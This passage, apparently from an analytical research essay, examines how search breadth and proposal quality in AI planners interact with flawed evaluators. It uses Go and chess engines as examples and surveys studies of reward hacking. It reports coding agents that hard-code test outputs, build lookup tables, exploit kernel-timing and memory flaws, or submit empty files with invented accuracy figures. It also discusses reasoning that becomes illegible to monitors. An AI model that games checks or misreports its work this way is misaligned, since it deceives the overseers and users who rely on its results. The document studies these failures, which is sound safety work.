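The clearest case of a planner moving away from human-like proposals comes from the board game Go. Google's program AlphaGo started with human-like proposals. It first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. Like Leela, it combined learned move proposals and position evaluations with a search.

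In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but about 100 moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. A Google post reproduced by History of Information put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000.

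A planner that drew three moves from the human distribution would have had at most a 3-in-10,000 chance of including move 37. AlphaGo's search included it, and the program's evaluations favored it. Human-like proposals therefore don't guarantee human-like choices when the search is wide enough.

But people can play improbable moves too. Two games later, Lee won with a move that Google gave the same one-in-10,000 odds. A Go position can have hundreds of legal moves. If 200 of them each had a probability of one in 10,000, people would play one of those moves 2% of the time.

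The next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it with random play and trained its network to predict both the winner and the moves its own search preferred. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version later won 89 of 100 games against a program that used the same algorithm with human data and handcrafted features.

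Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted professional play better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero therefore played better even though its proposals were less like a professional's.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, yet it rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use. After 47 hours of training, the one it played most often was common among professionals, but it later preferred a previously unknown variation. It took much longer to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn as beginners. Its play overlapped with human play where human ideas worked well, but nothing in its training kept its play human-like. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes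 how its successor, AlphaZero, also reached superhuman strength in chess and shogi, starting from random play and given only the rules.

### How far language models have followed

Despite its name, DeepSeek-R1-Zero is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero, because it started from a language model that had learned from human text. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to this pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning.

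Removing human text as well would be much harder. Even a game of Go between two random players has a winner, so a program can start learning from its first game, whereas a program that writes random tokens will practically never solve a math problem. Yue and colleagues argue that a language model therefore needs pretraining to find any rewards at all. They add that most text unlike what the pretrained model would write is nonsense, which training discourages. This helps keep the model's proposals near human text, though the effect could weaken once the model finds unfamiliar methods that work.

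A model could also write its own training problems, so that people supply neither the problems nor the answers. If it had been pretrained on human text, its first problems would be human-like. Later ones would depend on what earlier rounds had rewarded, and after enough rounds they could be very different from any that people would write. A reliable checker would keep the answers correct, but it wouldn't keep the problems or methods human-like.

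Human influence can also become less direct through distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Yue and colleagues found that distillation did extend what a model could solve. The new model inherits whatever reinforcement learning taught the old one to propose, including any methods people wouldn't have used.

### Reasoning that no longer reads like ordinary language

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can change even when their ideas don't. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing requires the reasoning to be readable. Sullivan and Koller describe how DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Its developers added a penalty for mixing languages, which made the reasoning easier to read but reduced performance. (Bilingual people mix languages too, so this alone doesn't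 show that the model had invented its own way of writing.)

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, later found stranger examples in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, including the phrase "Ear illusions" and other fragments with no clear meaning. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study by Arun Jose, which found that frontier models sometimes write illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning. Removing those passages considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the models were using them.

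To find out when such drift occurs, Sullivan and Koller trained copies of three small models on grade-school math problems, some by reinforcement learning and others on written solutions. They then showed three other models part of each trained model's reasoning, without the original question, and asked them to guess the trained model's final answer. They considered the reasoning more legible the easier it was to guess the answer.

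Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already solved many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. Its reasoning stayed about as legible as that of copies trained on written solutions. Llama and Gemma could solve few of the problems at first, so they had more to learn. Their reasoning became harder to follow than that of the copies trained on written solutions, even when Sullivan and Koller matched the copies for accuracy. Separately trained copies also had more trouble reading each other's reasoning, which suggests that their reasoning had changed in different ways.

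This fits the idea that reasoning drifts when a model has to find new methods, but the evidence is limited. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen differed from the other two in more than its initial ability. Training on written solutions also directly teaches a model to write legibly. A low legibility score could mean that a model was using its own shorthand or that its reasoning was muddled.

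Sullivan and Koller also proved that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They took this to suggest that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. However, they measured drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, and included the final answer as well as the reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never did would have infinite drift by this measure, even if it explained everything in plain English. The theorem therefore doesn't show that reasoning must become less readable to improve.

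Readable reasoning matters for Shah's reply to Turner because an evaluator that can't follow the reasoning behind a plan, such as the one to release DNA in a pond, has little to judge except the plan's instructions.

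## Can a planner that considers few plans at a time still push hard on its evaluator?

Although Turner's pseudocode considers only five modifications at a time, it may evaluate dozens or hundreds over a whole decision. The n-fold bound limits each round to a five-fold change but allows a much larger change when the rounds build on each other.

### Ten rounds of five

Suppose the planner draws five independent modifications of its current plan in each round and adopts the highest-scoring one. After ten rounds, it has evaluated 50 candidates. We can measure the selection pressure by comparing it with a planner that makes ten random modifications and adopts each one regardless of its score.

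Each round makes any particular modification at most five times as likely, so a sequence of ten modifications can become up to $5^{10}$ times as likely, or about 9.8 million. KL divergence adds up over the rounds. Best-of-5 contributes at most 0.81 nats per round, which gives a total of at most

$$10\left(\log 5 - \frac{4}{5}\right) \approx 8.1 \text{ nats}.$$

A planner that chose just once among n complete plans would need about 8,900 of them to reach the same figure.

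These numbers are large only because each round builds on the result of the one before. If the planner started from scratch each round and remembered its best plan so far, ten rounds of five would be the same as best-of-50, with a 50-fold ceiling and at most 2.9 nats.

For example, suppose a plan fools the evaluator only if it contains ten particular steps, and the planner proposes each of them a fifth of the time. A randomly sampled plan contains all ten about once in ten million times. Now suppose the planner instead chooses one step at a time, drawing five candidates and keeping the one the evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator always scores the ten particular steps highest, the planner picks each one 67% of the time and ends up with all ten about 1.9% of the time.

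| Method | Evaluations | Ceiling on any plan's increase | Ceiling on KL (nats) | Chance of the ten-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice among 50 complete plans | 50 | 50-fold | 2.9 | 0.0005% |
| One choice among 8,900 complete plans | 8,900 | 8,900-fold | 8.1 | 0.09% |
| Ten rounds of five modifications | 50 | 9.8 million-fold | 8.1 | 1.9% |

Even in this example, which favors the error at every step, the fooling plan becomes about 180,000 times as likely, far below the ceiling. Real planners would usually stay further below the ceiling. Turner's loop stops when it finds no improvement, and improvements get rarer as the plan gets better. A generator that repeats itself wastes some of its draws. Several sequences of modifications can also lead to the same plan, in which case the plan's probability rises by a smaller factor than that of the sequence that produced it.

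How much evaluator error builds up over the rounds also depends on the kind of error. If a planner's mood distorts its scores and changes between rounds, the final score contains only the last round's distortion, whereas an error in judging a feature of the plan remains as long as the feature does. Suppose a plan has ten parts, and the evaluator misjudges each part by a fixed amount that varies as much as the parts' true values do. If the planner spends one round on each part and picks the highest-scoring of five options each time, the finished plan is overrated by about 2.6 standard deviations. Choosing once among 50 complete plans leaves it overrated by 1.6, and matching the ten rounds would take about 5,000 complete plans. The plan's true value rises by the same amount as the error, so a planner has good reason to work in rounds.

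A language model that reasons in writing can do something similar. It writes out an approach, notices a problem, and goes back to try something else, often considering only one candidate at a time. The pressure on its evaluator depends on how much it keeps when it goes back. If it starts over 20 times with unrelated ideas, it has drawn about 20 candidates, and the ceiling is 20-fold. If it makes 20 successive choices between two continuations and builds on each, the ceiling is $2^{20}$, or about a million-fold. The accepted steps also stay in the text it reads while judging later ones, so one early mistake can bias many later evaluations in the same direction.

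*COBALT* (2026) describes this kind of pressure in coding. Language models revised their programs over several turns in response to test results, some of which were wrong. The models couldn't change the tests and received no further training while revising. To do well, a model had to keep a correct program when a wrong test result counted against it, and even the latest models failed to do so in a considerable number of cases.

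### Programs that evolve

In evolutionary program search, the repetition is explicit. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the results, and the high-scoring programs become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind announced a system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Among other things, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known method, which dates from 1969. Algebra can confirm such a method exactly, and with an exact checker, evaluator errors don't accumulate however many rounds the search runs.

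Few evaluators are that good. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), an outside user then examined some of them and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company admitted that combining evolution with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox" (quoted in the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

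A memory exploit can be simple. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists one in which the kernel does nothing, and the evaluation code reads the kernel's output from memory the kernel never wrote to. If the correct answer is still there from an earlier calculation, the kernel passes and looks extremely fast. A model could propose such a kernel on its first try, perhaps by accident, so the Sakana incident doesn't show how much the repetition contributed. Evolution certainly does contribute by making a kernel with a false high score the parent of many others.

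Sakana's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, acknowledges that existing benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and introduces a stricter one. Other developers have kept running into the problem. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents that moved work to background threads, which the timer did not measure. Some computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned a stored copy once timing began.

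A better test of repetition compares the same search after different numbers of rounds. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* did this with three language models and 43 kernel tasks, using a search that made five drafts at a time, the same number as in Turner's code. The search was given each kernel's speed when run by itself. The researchers also measured whether the kernel sped up the training of a whole model, which was the real aim. The share of tasks with an apparent gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

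The researchers counted every apparent gain that came without a real one as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. But some of these kernels probably ran faster by themselves and made no difference to a large model. Those cases are closer to the ordinary optimizer's curse than to cheating. The widening gap still fits the idea that repeated rounds build up evaluator error.

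*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing whole programs from a specification. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. In one run, the task was to write a C compiler. The search first produced a real compiler, 7,900 lines long, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a lookup table of the expected output for each visible test. The search selected the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

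Across all tasks, more steps did not reliably reduce the difference between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings they increased it. But the typical difference stayed fairly flat with a strategy that refined a single program and kept the best version so far.

Many rounds can even reduce gaming if the evaluator is hard to exploit. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code over eight days. The research agent could see one set of scores while it worked, but a rewrite was kept only if it improved scores on separate data hidden from the research agent. Seven passed. On a family of kernel tasks not used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%. The rate was 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. This is one run, but it suggests that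 repetition amplifies whatever the evaluator rewards, including honest work.

### When the first proposal is an exploit

Reinforcement learning also applies many small selections in sequence, and these change the proposal distribution itself. Suppose a coding model uses an exploit in one of every 10,000 attempts. A training run with a million attempts would produce it about 100 times even if it never became more common. If each of those 100 occasions raised the odds of the exploit by 10%, the model would end up using it in 58% of its attempts. A planner built on this model would probably get an exploit even if it drew only one candidate, which is the simplest form of Shah's concern.

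Coding agents provide the best measurements of how often this happens. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming tasks so that no program could follow its specification and also pass. The models had instructions to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so every pass involved cheating. When one test had the wrong expected result, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. In one case, the tests required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text.

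These models could submit up to 10 times and saw which tests had failed, but the extra submissions made little difference to how often they cheated. On software projects with contradictory tests, the average cheating rate was 33% with one submission and 38% with several, so the models often cheated without failing first. The instructions mattered far more. On short problems with contradictory tests, looser wording raised GPT-5's rate from 1% to 92%. The share of exploits among a model's proposals therefore depends on the situation as well as on training.

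In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave impossible short problems to newer Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Every cheat was code written to satisfy the faulty test. In 16 of the 55 cheating runs, the agent wrote this code in its first draft, before running any tests. There were 360 runs on this type of task, so at least 4% of first drafts contained an exploit. At that rate, a planner choosing among three candidates would pick an exploit at most about 13% of the time.

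An agent's first draft isn't necessarily its first idea, though. The agents could read the tests before writing any code, and Anthropic's service hides the model's reasoning, so some of these agents may have considered and rejected an honest program. The single submissions in the study by Zhong and colleagues may not have been first ideas either, because the agents could run code before submitting. Both studies show that exploits don't require many visible attempts, but neither counts the candidates an agent considered within one attempt.

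Impossible tasks also leave an agent no honest way to pass. But *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could solve honestly, with no retries. The rate at which models used exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One task asked for a trained prediction model and a report on its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

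DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, but its later training consisted mainly of imitating examples. It used exploits only 0.6% of the time. The difference in exploit rates must come from the later training, which differed in more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) followed models through training on written solutions and then reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for passing exploitable tests. On HumanEval, a separate set of short coding problems, the rate of exploits rose from 4% to 41% in one 7-billion-parameter model and from 3% to 38% in another. These exploits took a different form than those in training, so the models had learned something more general than a particular trick.

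Training doesn't always have this effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, but more capable models did not cheat more. The institute attributes much of the variation in cheating to how developers trained each model. The models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it first. We would expect this if the exploit came directly from the proposal distribution, although at least one model often skipped written reasoning altogether.

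Evidence about the trend over time is mixed. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found no significant change across models released at different times. The three commercial coding agents they tested hard-coded answers in 0% to 2.1% of attempts at clear problems, but in 22% to 44% of attempts at nine problems where the tests rejected some valid answers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran a benchmark after blocking ways for agents to find leaked answers. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point, while the newer Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1 points and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. The newer models may be more willing to use leaked answers or just better at finding them.

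### Fakes among the ordinary plans

The agents in these studies may not have been deceiving themselves. When Ghosh asked them for a final report, all 55 that had cheated said they had written special code for the test. They seem to have chosen their programs because they correctly judged that the programs would pass, but passing the test was the wrong goal.

A reader of Turner's posts made this into an objection. Suppose training was slightly off, and an AI that should value diamonds also values "Liemonds", fakes that are far cheaper to make. The AI considers three projects: simulating superintelligences that might trick it, studying how to make diamonds, and studying how to make Liemonds. It rejects the first, as Turner predicted. It then chooses Liemonds, which is the right decision by its own standard because it can make so many more of them.

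The AI can make fakes without strange plans or a wide search. If a third of its ordinary proposals are for Liemonds and these always score highest, it will make fakes a third of the time when it acts on its first idea and 70% of the time when it chooses among three. Narrowing the search helps somewhat, but the AI still makes many fakes when it doesn't search at all.

Shah described a more gradual version, in which an AI that makes diamonds discovers a process that uses less energy but leaves a few impurities. It has to decide whether the result still counts as a diamond, and because it cares about efficiency, it will face many such decisions. Each change is a sensible engineering proposal, but after enough of them the product may be something the AI's designers would never have accepted in one step.

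Turner would not count this as the optimizer's curse. He pointed out that a child who likes mocha when a parent likes latte isn't searching for ways to exploit the difference, and he argued that an agent's values can be imperfect without leading to disaster. This is a fair answer to the claim that every imperfect value leads to a search for its worst errors, but an AI can still fill a warehouse with Liemonds without searching for errors.

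A defender of narrow search can still argue, with some justification, that errors on ordinary plans are smaller and easier to notice than the ones a full search would find. Someone who checks 300 plans has a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one plan in 100 at least once. To have the same chance of seeing an error that affects one plan in a million, they would need to check about three million.

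This assumes that the person checking can recognize the error. If the AI came to value Liemonds because its trainers mistook them for diamonds, the same trainers could inspect any number of Liemonds without noticing a problem. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar failure in a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the hidden ones, and nearly all the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs. The standard collection had checked only whether valid programs ran correctly, so a single invalid program could have exposed the flaw when any number of additional valid ones would not.

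The compiler's flaw was fairly small, but other ordinary errors were larger. Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits like the lookup table. Far more often, an agent wrote plausible code for each feature but never made the features work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Visible scores exceeded hidden scores by at most 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, and by up to 100 points for those with more than 25,000.

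Errors that look ordinary can also be harder to spot. Zhong and colleagues asked language models to find cases of cheating in records of agents' work. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software projects. In one case they missed, the agent was supposed to stop using some outdated settings but kept giving them priority because a faulty test required it. The agent explained that this preserved "backward compatibility", a common and often legitimate reason in software work.

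People who notice an error may still have trouble correcting it. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, to show the agents what they had been missing. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, as the agents struggled to satisfy more tests at once. More capable models had smaller gaps on average, but even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests.

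## Does greater capability come from wider search or from better proposals?

A developer can improve a planner's decisions by having it evaluate more candidates or by training it to propose better ones. If planners become more capable through better proposals, search could stay narrow and Turner's protection could last, but the protection will weaken if they improve mainly by searching more widely.

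### What another candidate is worth

Suppose that the scores of a planner's proposals follow a bell curve. The chance that a single proposal scores more than z standard deviations above average shrinks roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, and the best of n proposals typically lies near the point where this chance is 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

$$z \approx \sqrt{2\log n}.$$

The estimate is somewhat too high, especially for small n, but it shows how slowly the best score grows. Going from 5 to 10 candidates raises the expected best score by 0.38 standard deviations. Going from 100 to 200 adds 0.24, and going from one million to two million adds less than 0.14, although it requires a million more evaluations.

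A better proposal distribution improves every candidate. If training raises the average proposal by one standard deviation without changing the spread, the best of n candidates also rises by one standard deviation, whatever n is. To get the same improvement by sampling more, a planner that now considers five candidates would need about 40, and one that considers 100 would need about 2,600.

Flaws in the evaluator strengthen the case for better proposals over wider search. When the evaluator's errors vary as much as the plans' true values do, half of any gain in score from extra candidates is error. A planner choosing among five candidates would then need about 120 to raise the chosen plan's true value by one standard deviation, and the expected error would rise by the same amount. Better proposals would bring the same gain in true value with no extra error, provided that training improved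 the plans themselves. A developer who trains the proposer with the same flawed evaluator may partly be teaching it to propose plans that the evaluator overrates.

Training may also change the spread. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's proposals more alike, as the tests with 256 attempts showed. Suppose it raises the average by one standard deviation but halves the spread. The best of five proposals improves from 1.16 to 1.58, while the best of 100 falls from 2.51 to 2.25. The trained model's best proposal is better up to about 27 candidates and worse after that. A developer who trains a model this way has less to gain from searching widely with it afterward.

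### The record in chess

Chess programmers have long weighed wide search against selective search. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero played the version of Stockfish that had won the previous year's computer championship. That version scored positions with a formula based on features such as piece values and king safety. It skipped branches that couldn't affect the result and looked less deeply at moves that seemed unpromising, but it still evaluated 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

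AlphaZero could search far fewer positions than Stockfish because, like Leela, it spent most of its effort on moves that its network considered probable or that had led to good results so far. With one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Critics objected that Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. The two programs also ran on different hardware, and AlphaZero used far more computation per position, so the 875-fold difference in positions searched exaggerates the difference in effort.

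*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* calls AlphaZero's method "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search". "Human-like" refers to how selectively AlphaZero searched, since it learned which moves to propose from self-play rather than human games. Its search was narrow only compared with Stockfish's. AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million in a minute, while Turner's planner looks at five modifications in a round. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. In the bell-curve model, the gains from better proposals and more candidates simply add together, but here good proposals seem to have made further search more worthwhile.

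Stockfish has since recovered the lead. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network that scores positions quickly on an ordinary processor, and kept the wide search. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, Stockfish has won 12 straight seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest between chess programs. In the 2025 final, it beat Leela, which follows AlphaZero's design, by 57.5 to 42.5. In the season that ended in April 2026, Leela didn't reach the final, where Stockfish beat a newer engine called Reckless 59 to 41. A forum thread, *TCEC S29 division P started* (2026), lists Leela third in the top division, behind those two.

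The difference in strength between the two approaches is small, however. Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) rates Stockfish at 3,728 and Leela at 3,693, which means Stockfish should score about 55% against Leela. A poster in another thread, *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), noted that Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in that season's division, though over only a few games. The result also depends on the hardware. TCEC gives neural engines such as Leela eight high-end graphics cards and the others 256 processor cores, and there is no obvious way to judge whether that split is fair.

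Chess therefore doesn't clearly favor wider search or better proposals. Very wide search with a fast evaluator is slightly ahead of more selective search with better proposals, but both programs rely heavily on both search and proposals. Leela's policy network without search was rated about 2,270 in tests by Sandmann and colleagues, some 1,400 points below the full engine's rating. Those tests used an older network and a different rating scale, but a gap that large must come mostly from search.

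Wide search is also unusually low-risk in chess, because a program that overrates a position can correct the error by looking further ahead. If it looks far enough, it reaches checkmate or a draw, where the rules determine the score. Someone planning a year of research can't look ahead to a point where the outcome is certain.

### Training in place of search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained AlphaZero-style agents with different amounts of compute on boards of different sizes. Playing strength rose with the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate on every board. Training and search could also substitute for each other. An agent trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search to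 play equally well, until there was no search left to replace.

A developer pays for training once but pays for search at every decision, which seems to favor training for a widely used system. The arithmetic is less one-sided. Let T be the cost of training, S the cost of search for one decision, and N the number of decisions. At Jones's exchange rate, strength grows with $1.2\log T + \log S$. For a fixed total budget $T + NS$, strength is highest when

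$$T = 1.2\,NS.$$

The developer should therefore spend a little over half of the budget on training and the rest on search, however many decisions the system will make. Those decisions share the search budget, so each one gets a wider search if the total budget grows faster than the number of decisions, even though training gets the larger share. Nobody knows whether training and search trade off at the same rate outside Hex, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar growth in strength with training compute for Connect Four and Pentago.

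Jones also noticed that the results looked as if each agent had a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the agent with the better strategy won. If two agents draw $n_1$ and $n_2$ strategies from the same distribution, the first holds the best one with probability $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. An agent with twice the compute would then win two games out of three, whether the pools held 5 and 10 strategies or one million and two million. Each doubling improves the best strategy by less than the last, but adds as many wins against an opponent that had equal compute before the doubling.

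Search can also produce better proposals. In *Efficient Test-time Inference for Generative Planning Models with OCL Search*, Gieselmann, Samson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to write plans for puzzles such as Sokoban and Blocksworld, in which the planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Their search lets the network write several steps ahead and considers alternatives only at steps where the network was unsure. If each step has b options and the network is confident at a fraction γ of the steps, the average number of options to explore falls from b to

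$$(1-\gamma)\,b + \gamma.$$

The search tries only the network's top choice when the network is confident, and all five options when it isn't. If the network is confident 90% of the time, the search tries an average of 1.4 options per step. Looking ten steps ahead then takes about 100 positions instead of the 12 million needed to try everything. On problems with known shortest solutions, this search found a shortest solution 87.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for an AlphaZero-style tree search using the same amount of computation.

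Gieselmann and colleagues then retrained the network on plans that the search had found, and repeated this twice more. The final system found shortest plans for every Blocksworld problem and 94.7% of Sokoban problems. In the same running time, best-of-n with the original network reached 13.5% and 51.3%. (The comparison changes the search method as well as the network, so better proposals account for only part of the difference.)

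AlphaZero and Leela improved in much the same way, and language models do something similar when they learn from their own successful attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes repeated sampling as central to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Searching widely during training thus leads to better proposals later, and this is one source of the earlier selection that Shah pointed to.

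### Repeated sampling with an exact checker

With an exact checker, wide search is safe from evaluator error, so the remaining question is how much the extra attempts help.

If a model has a fixed chance of solving a problem, its chance of failing every attempt shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Progress is slower over a varied set of problems. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that coverage (pass@k over a set of problems) grows roughly as a power law in the number of samples for math, code and formal proofs.

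*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives this from the mixture of easy and hard problems. After n attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/n. If the density of problems near a success rate of zero follows $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$, where c and α are constants, then for large n

$$1-\text{coverage} \approx c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(α) is also a constant. A small α means many problems are very hard for the model. If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of unsolved problems, so reducing that share from 40% to 5% takes a thousand times as many attempts.

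On hard problems, wider search and better proposals can substitute for each other. If each attempt has a small chance p of success, the chance that all n attempts fail is close to $e^{-pn}$, which depends only on p times n. A model that is ten times as likely to find the proof on each attempt therefore needs about a tenth as many attempts for the same chance of success. The exception is a problem that the model has no chance of solving, where only a better proposer helps.

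Without an exact checker, much of the gain from sampling disappears. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that majority voting and selection by a reward model level off well below coverage. On a hard set of geometry problems in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but a learned selector's accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. The extra samples contained many correct answers that the selector didn't choose.

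Better proposals didn't help this selector much either. Switching to a larger, 14-billion-parameter generator raised coverage at 16 samples by 2.8 percentage points and the selector's accuracy by 0.6 points, a gain that could easily be chance. The evaluator held the system back, so a developer in this position would do best to improve it, which would also make wider search more useful.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also describes experiments from 2025 on how to divide computing between writing solutions and having a model check them. The best number of solutions grew as the 0.57 power of total compute, and the best number of checks as the 0.39 power. With 100 times the computing, the best numbers rise about 14-fold for solutions and sixfold for checks. On these figures, cheaper computing leads to both considerably wider search and more careful evaluation.

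### Parallel reasoning and agent teams

Several AI companies have built wider search into their products. Google's Gemini Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, both from 2025, explore several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. For some of the coding scores it published that year, Anthropic had Claude make several attempts, discarded those that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to pick from the rest. This is best-of-n with a learned evaluator, applied after the tests, which are closer to an exact checker.

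Teams of agents are harder to classify, because the number of agents alone indicates little about selection pressure. If ten agents each write a different part of a program, the team does ten times the work without choosing among more candidates. If all ten attempt the same part and a lead agent keeps one attempt, the search breadth for that part is ten. Many teams do both, and when the lead agent builds on each chosen result, the choices can multiply as they do over repeated rounds.

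Published scores often don't help determine whether greater capability comes from wider search or better proposals. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that the meaning of a score for N attempts depends on whether the attempts are independent, whether they refine each other, and whether the model keeps training during the test. It recommends that developers report their search budgets.

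Laboratories also do not seem to have published how many attempts lay behind the AI-written mathematical proofs of 2026. A proof can be checked without that number. But a model that succeeds one time in three and a model that succeeds one time in 10,000 can produce the same proof if the second makes enough attempts. The proofs therefore establish that AI systems can reach these results, but not how much came from better proposals and how much from wider search.

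### What two years of cheaper computing would buy

Even with diminishing returns, search will get wider if candidates become cheap enough. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how fast the lowest cost of reaching a given score is falling on five tests of math, science and games. It fell about 13-fold a year overall, 7- to 10-fold on games and 16- to 19-fold on math.

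Suppose a budget buys five candidates per decision today, and the price of a candidate of the same quality falls 13-fold a year. In two years the same budget buys 169 times as many, or 845. The expected best score rises from 1.16 standard deviations above average to 3.19. If the evaluator's errors vary as much as true values do, the expected error of the chosen plan rises from 0.8 standard deviations to 2.3, and its true value rises by the same amount. The probability of choosing a one-in-a-million plan is at most five in a million with five candidates, and at most about one in 1,200 with 845.

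The 13-fold rate may be much too high for this purpose. It tracks the cheapest model at a given score, so a planner would have to keep switching to newer models, whose proposals might not be as varied. The decline also slows with time. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used posted prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of the same model fell only about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, Zhu found a roughly twofold fall each year. The twofold figure is uncertain, because leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it considerably.

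| Annual fall in price | Candidates after two years | Expected best score (standard deviations) | Expected error of the chosen plan (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.16 | 0.8 |
| 1.1-fold (Zhu, same model) | 6 | 1.27 | 0.9 |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | 21 | 1.89 | 1.3 |
| 5-fold (*The Price of Progress*, low) | 125 | 2.59 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold (*The Price of Progress*, high) | 500 | 3.04 | 2.1 |
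| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 845 | 3.19 | 2.3 |

The price estimates differ enormously, but the last two columns differ much less, because the best score grows slowly with the number of candidates. Even at the fastest rate, two years of cheaper sampling add about 1.4 standard deviations of true value. A model whose average proposal was that much better would give the same gain with five candidates and no extra evaluator error. The ceiling on rare plans, however, rises in proportion to the number of candidates.

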